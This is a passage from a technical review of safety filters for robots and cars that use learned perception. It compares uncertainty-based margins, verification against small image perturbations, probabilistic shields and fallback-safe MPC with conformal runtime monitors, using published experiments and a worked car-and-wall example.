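Cautious drivers produce little data close to walls, where the estimate matters most. A filter learned from their recordings will tend to put its boundary where they stopped. Castañeda and colleagues see using only safe demonstrations as an advantage, because nobody has to crash a robot to train the filter. They also ask the person collecting the data to exclude states from which a crash is already unavoidable.

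UNISafe measures how what such data leave out affects a filter. It starts with 1,000 expert runs of the simulated car that never entered a doomed state, adds different numbers of random runs, and checks how well each resulting filter distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. Each score below is the mean of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing would score 0.5.

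| Random runs added | Known failures only | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Keeping the system away from unfamiliar states helps a lot when there are no examples of failure, and adding just ten random runs improves the results further. With 500 random runs, the constraint no longer adds anything. It is mostly a substitute for missing data, and collecting that data is better where engineers can do so safely.

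Extending the tested region is often easier for a state estimator than for a controller. The network needs images and true distances, not examples of good driving, so the engineers could park the car at 2 m, measure the distance with a tape and take photographs. That would extend the tested region for a stationary car, but not for one braking hard.

### Familiarity is also an estimate

To check whether the car is in the tested region, the filter has to use the same estimate, or a network's internal representation of the image. In the example with the half-size marker, the car is 2 m from the wall and the network estimates 4 m. The rule v ≤ d̂ − 3.2 then allows the car to approach at 0.8 m/s.

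If a system starts inside the region and the estimates there are accurate, the contract argument implies that the filter detects the boundary in time and the system never reaches the places where the check would fail. The argument doesn't cover a car switched on at 2 m, or a change in the surroundings that makes a tested distance look different. UNISafe likewise assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear.

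Learned world models make this harder because they tend to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking latent states. A filter that checked only the latent state kept the simulated car safe in 64% of runs. Checking the state and action together raised this to 77%, and using UNISafe's measure of disagreement about the next step raised it to 97%. Checking how well the model can predict therefore seems to work better than checking whether the state looks familiar.

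No measure can recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three ways of giving the filter information about safety: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including safety labels in the world model's own training, and adding a separate encoder trained only on those labels. In the last two, the labels can influence what the encoder keeps, but only for hazards that someone has labelled, which excludes those nobody has seen.

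Kang and colleagues extend their theory to systems that observe only part of their state. The same training procedure works, but its error limit gains a term for how much the next observation can vary for the same current observation and action. That term is large for the two markers, because the same image and speed lead to different next images. They did not test this extension, and their experiments gave the filter the simulator's own state variables.

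## Can the system detect that it has left the validated region and respond?

A car that starts up 2 m from the wall is already in the untested strip, and a pedestrian may force it to brake harder than it did in any test drive. Several designs therefore monitor the estimate for signs of error during operation. The filter can then widen its error margin, or the system can switch to a fallback that doesn't need the estimate. Both responses require the system to detect that the estimate has become unreliable without access to the true state.

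### A margin that follows an uncertainty score

Yun and Azizan chose the wider margin for ATOM-CBF (2025; conference proceedings 2026). Their filter uses the MR-CBF condition, but ε changes with every sensor reading.

They start with a score that should be low for familiar readings and high for unfamiliar ones. They tried two ways to compute it. One uses a deep ensemble of five networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. As in UNISafe, the score measures disagreement among the networks, here as the variance of their outputs.

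The other method, SCOD, needs only one trained network. It uses the curvature of the training loss, or how sharply the network's error on the training data rises when its weights change. Some weights can change a lot with little effect on this error, so the data hardly determine them. The score is high if the output for a new reading depends heavily on such weights.

The score then has to be converted into metres. Yun and Azizan take calibration readings with known true states and drop those whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average. They divide each remaining error by its score and keep the largest ratio. In operation,

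margin = largest ratio × current score

They calculate a ratio for each part of the state and combine the results into a single margin. In their first experiment, SCOD's ratio for distance was 0.0369 m per unit of score. The average calibration score was 4.28, so the distance part of the margin was usually about 16 cm. Unfamiliar readings scored roughly 2.5 times as high, which raised the distance part to about 39 cm.

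Suppose the car from the earlier examples uses this method. In the calibration images the score is 1 and the largest error is 0.2 m, so the ratio of error to score is 0.2 and the rule becomes v ≤ d̂ − 1 − 0.2 × score. During this approach, the estimate is exact until the distance d falls to 3 m, and below that it is too high by 0.3 × (3 − d). Where the car stops depends on how quickly the score rises below 3 m.

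| Rise in score per metre | Car stops at | Error there | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 m | 0.77 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.5 | 0.75 m | 0.68 m | 0.43 m |
| 1 | 1.00 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 1.36 m | 0.49 m | 0.85 m |
| 5 | 1.94 m | 0.32 m | 1.26 m |

The car still crosses the 1 m line if the score rises too slowly, and it stops almost a metre early if the score rises quickly. The engineers can't tell beforehand which row applies, because they have no true distances measured in the strip to compare with the score.

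### No collisions, but errors beyond the margin

Yun and Azizan tested the filter on a simulated small racing car that scans its surroundings with a laser. They trained the filter's network on round obstacles with radii of 10 to 50 cm, and the car always reached the goal among these obstacles when it used the plain CBF filter. They then replaced the obstacles with squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m, and ran 1,000 trials with each filter.

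| | Plain CBF filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Distance error within its margin | – | 20.6% of the time | 70.3% of the time |
| Angle error within its margin | – | 54.4% of the time | 99.99% of the time |

The ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but its scores for unfamiliar scans were often ten or more times higher. The resulting margins were so wide that the car usually got stuck.

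With SCOD, the car was both safe and useful, even though its distance error exceeded the distance margin almost 80% of the time. The filter's combined margin is about 11% larger than the distance margin alone, so the theorem's premise may have held somewhat more often than the table indicates, but it is unlikely to have held most of the time.

Parts of the set-up may explain why the car still didn't crash. The filter treated each obstacle as a circle drawn around its corners, which left free space along the sides of a triangle or star. It was also meant to keep the car from pointing at that circle, which is stricter than avoiding contact. Some of the errors may have made the car drive more cautiously, for example if the estimator placed an obstacle too close. The trials are good evidence that the method prevents collisions with these obstacles, but the certificate's premise was false for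 much of the driving.

The second experiment used a four-legged robot with a camera, whose network was trained on high-contrast scenes containing a sphere. The test scenes instead contained a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. By design, the nominal controller steered the robot at the obstacle. In 100 trials per filter, the robot collided in 97% of trials with the plain filter and in none with either adaptive version. But the robot had no goal to reach, so a filter that kept it standing still would also have avoided every collision.

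In both experiments, the researchers changed the obstacles or the lighting, but they did not test what happens when a new controller or the filter's own braking brings the system into unfamiliar states. Yun and Azizan offer no formal guarantee for unfamiliar readings and point out that conformal prediction would not provide one either.

### Margins that depend on location

Engineers who know where an estimator is weak can give the filter a map of the estimator's errors. Van Dolderen's (2025) master's thesis, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, does this for a simulated robot that has to pass through narrow gaps. Beacons help the robot find its position, so its estimates are more accurate near them.

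With a single worst-case margin, the robot needed 0.97 m of free space beyond its own size to get through a gap. A margin based on the local error reduced this to 0.45 m. Van Dolderen also replaced the global Lipschitz constants with local ones, which reduced it to 0.34 m. Only this last version reached the goal. There were no collisions, but the main comparison used just three runs per robot and environment. When he raised the maximum noise by half, even the last version got stuck.

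The robot has to look up its margin at its estimated position, which may be wrong, so the filter uses the highest noise level anywhere within the maximum error of that estimate. This works only if the maximum error is correct, and the proof likewise assumes that the reported error is never too small. The proof also requires the steepest local slopes, but the robot's supervisor ignores some of them in tight gaps and slows the robot instead.

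Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, model measurement noise with a formula instead of a map. They assume that part of the noise grows in proportion to the measured quantity, and build this into a Kalman filter that gives the safety filter an estimate and its uncertainty. For a sensor that measures distance, this noise is smallest close to the wall. That may be right for many sensors, but the car's network is least accurate there, so the Kalman filter's uncertainty would be lowest in the untested strip.

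### Guaranteed bounds for small changes to the image

The filter in *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) protects against attacks that fool a neural network by slightly changing the pixels of an image. For each new image, a verification tool calculates limits on what the network could output if no pixel changed by more than a set amount. The filter widens these limits by the network's own maximum error, then looks for a command that is safe for every state in the resulting range.

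In a simulation, an aircraft steered along a runway using images of only 8 by 16 pixels. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 pushed the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway, and each calculation took about 32 milliseconds.

The range also adapts to the state. In a second simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along one diagonal, an attack of the same size caused larger errors in some places, and the filter became more conservative there.

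In a simpler system, the researchers compared GUARDIAN with earlier filters. The R-CBF was equally cautious at both edges of the safe set, although the sensor was much more sensitive at one of them. A version from *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) that tunes itself during operation was less cautious but left the safe set at the edge where the sensor was more sensitive. When the researchers doubled the disturbance, the MR-CBF filter could no longer find a permitted command, while GUARDIAN kept the system safe.

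GUARDIAN's guarantee covers any change to the image up to the chosen size, whether from an attacker or sensor noise, but not the network's error on an unaltered image. Like the MR-CBF theorem, GUARDIAN assumes that calibration has already established a maximum for that error.

In the car example, the network estimates 2.3 m when the true distance is 2 m. The verification tool might correctly prove that no small change to the pixels can move this estimate by more than 5 cm. This proof would show that the estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate. Adding the 0.2 m margin gives a range of 2.05 m to 2.55 m, which still excludes the true distance.

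The proof also requires that one direction of command makes the system safer in every state within the range. Braking always helps a car facing a wall, but no single direction of command is always safer for a robot that might be on either side of a pillar. In their later work with the four-legged robot, Rober and colleagues note that filters that consider a whole set of states become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer around an obstacle.

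### Tracking the probability of each state

Where the methods above need a margin, Scarbro and Mangal use their confidence intervals for how often the perception system gives each output in each state. Their shield, a safety filter for systems with a finite number of states, combines these intervals with a model of how the system moves. It allows an action only if the action is safe with a chosen probability under every interpretation that fits the observations so far.

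Their worked example has two states, which for the car could be "far" and "near". Suppose the probability that the car is far is between 40% and 60% before the next image, and the network then outputs "far". According to the test data, it does so 70% to 90% of the time when the car is far, and 20% to 40% of the time when the car is near. Bayes' rule puts the new probability between 54% and 87%. If driving on is safe only when the car is far, and the shield requires a probability of safety of at least 60%, it blocks the action because the probability could be as low as 54%.

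If the engineers have no test images from nearby, the 20% to 40% range widens to 0% to 100%. The same output then leaves the probability of being far anywhere between 32% and 100%. The lower limit falls as long as the shield includes "near" as a possible state with no data, even if no detector classifies the image as unfamiliar.

The drawback is that the system often has no permitted action. In a simulated aircraft-taxiing task, the strictest version of the shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, at the setting with the fewest failures. A simpler version using single probabilities instead of intervals failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. In a task where 50 states produced only three different observations, the strictest version reduced failures from 16% to 6% but got stuck in 80% of runs. The strictest version was also too slow for the two largest models.

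The guarantee weakens with each step. With a required probability of 95% per step, the theorem guarantees only a 36% probability that the aircraft stays safe for 20 steps. In the simulation, 66% of runs at that setting avoided failure.

Scarbro and Mangal call a change in the output probabilities "deployment shift" and consider it harder to handle than a change of controller. The intervals account for the limited number of test images, but fog or a tilted camera can push the true probabilities outside them. Engineers could add the camera's tilt to the state, but each added variable multiplies the number of states.

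### A recovery plan that is always available

Sometimes an estimate is so bad that no useful margin could cover the error. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulate a drone whose position estimate becomes random when its vision fails. They assume that a few simpler sensors, such as those for speed and tilt, still work, and ask what the drone can do with them alone.

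Their answer starts with a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can remain safe without the failed estimator. Examples include a drone that has landed in a field and a car parked at least 1 m from the wall.

The system then has to be able to reach the recovery set at all times. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of commands at every step, carries out the first one and plans again. Sinha and colleagues' controller makes two plans that begin with the same command. One continues the task, and the other has to reach the recovery set using only the simpler sensors, even with the worst errors and disturbances the designers allowed for. The controller may not use a command that leaves no such recovery plan. When a monitor raises an alarm, the system follows the recovery plan from the previous step, which is based on an estimate made before the fault.

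If the car that brakes at 5 m/s² is travelling at 5 m/s when the alarm comes at 3.2 m, it stops 0.7 m from the wall even if it brakes immediately. With a recovery plan, it must always be able to stop before the 1 m line, with the 0.2 m margin. At 3.2 m this leaves 2 m for braking, so the car may go no faster than about 4.5 m/s, ignoring the short delay between images.

In one simulation by Sinha and colleagues, the drone had to cross a busy road without landing on it. Its monitor was perfect, so the alarm came at once. With a controller that looked for a landing place only after the alarm, the drone was already over the road and came down there. With a controller that had a recovery plan, the drone at first stayed within reach of the near side, slowed down, and crossed only when it could reach the far side.

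The proof requires the alarm to trigger no later than the moment the error first exceeds the margin. After that, the recovery plans may be wrong. If the faulty network estimates that the car is at 1.95 m when it is really at 1.5 m, the plan allows 75 cm for braking, but the car has only 50 cm left before the limit.

### How the alarm is set

Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway and uses a network to estimate its position. They trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then also ran the aircraft at other times of day and in rain and snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

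The monitor used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. It tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data. To choose the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded 100 runs with the true position and looked at the monitor's score at the first fault in each run. They then applied a form of conformal prediction to these scores. The probability of missing a fault is at most

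δ + 1/(N + 1) + shift

where δ is the tolerance the engineers choose, N is the number of calibration runs that contained a fault, and the last term measures how much the faults in use differ from those in calibration, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In 900 test runs, the monitor missed no more faults than the formula allows, and there were almost no false alarms even when the total permitted miss rate was only 5%. With a permitted rate of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Without the fallback, it would have left the runway in more than 80% of the runs with an alarm.

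The shift term includes changes caused by a new controller. Sinha and colleagues show that it is zero if the controller and the distribution of surroundings are the same in calibration and deployment. The calibration runs can also be safe, because a supervisor with access to the true state triggers the fallback. If a company later replaces the controller, this result no longer holds and the company has to calibrate again, even though one attraction of a safety filter was that the controller could change freely.

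Calibration also needs examples of faults. With fewer than 20, a monitor with a 5% tolerance always raises the alarm. The car's engineers have recorded 400 drives, but the error never exceeded the margin in any of them, so N is zero, the second term is 1, and the formula gives no guarantee.

### When the detector fails with the estimator

Most of these detectors learn from the same data as the estimator, so they may miss the same problems, especially when a new situation produces a familiar-looking image.

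For example, if braking tips the car's camera down by 2°, a wall at 5 m looks like one at 5.9 m. If all five networks in an ensemble learned from level images and judge distance by where the base of the wall appears in the image, they will all estimate about 5.9 m. They will disagree as little as they would on a normal image taken from 5.9 m, so the margin stays near 0.2 m even though the error is 0.9 m. An autoencoder will also reconstruct the image well, unless the horizon or some other detail reveals the tilt.

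Closer than 2.1 m, the base of the wall drops out of the picture. The image then looks unlike any in the training data, so a detector has a much better chance of flagging it. Between 3 m and 2.1 m, the outcome is harder to predict. The base of the wall is lower in the picture than in any training image, but five similar networks might all extend the same wrong trend and so agree with each other.

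The taxiing experiment shows that shared training data do not always cause shared failures. The estimator and the autoencoder both learned only from images taken on clear mornings, yet the autoencoder still detected the faults in bad weather. However, rain and snow visibly change the image, and the researchers had examples of these faults when they set the threshold.

Yun and Azizan's results give more reason for caution, because they show that a detector can recognize an unfamiliar scan without indicating how wrong the estimate is. SCOD gave a randomly chosen unfamiliar scan a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one about 96% of the time, but the margins calculated from those scores covered the distance error only about a fifth of the time.

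Their calibration also removes some of the most relevant evidence. They drop readings with unusual scores because a few combine a very low score with a noticeable error, which sharply raises the largest ratio of error to score. When they kept these readings, the ratio for distance more than doubled and the racing car reached its goal in only 28.3% of trials, down from 96.1%. By their figures, the reading responsible was off by roughly 6 to 12 cm, while the filtered ratio would have allowed only 2 to 5 cm. These errors are small, but they show that the score can be too low even for familiar data. Dropping these readings makes the filter usable by leaving out cases in which the detector failed.

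If the monitor gives low scores to many of the recorded faults, Sinha and colleagues' calibration instead lowers the threshold until the monitor catches them, which causes frequent false alarms. Engineers would then notice that the detector is poor, but only if their calibration runs include the faults it misses.

A different type of sensor could help when the camera images look normal. A tilt sensor would show that the camera has tipped forward, and comparing the estimate with wheel measurements could show that it is shrinking too slowly. No published experiment seems to have measured how often a learned detector misses faults caused by the system's own controller or filter. Engineers could measure this by switching between a cautious and a fast controller, recording the true state, and comparing the share of faults the detector misses under each.
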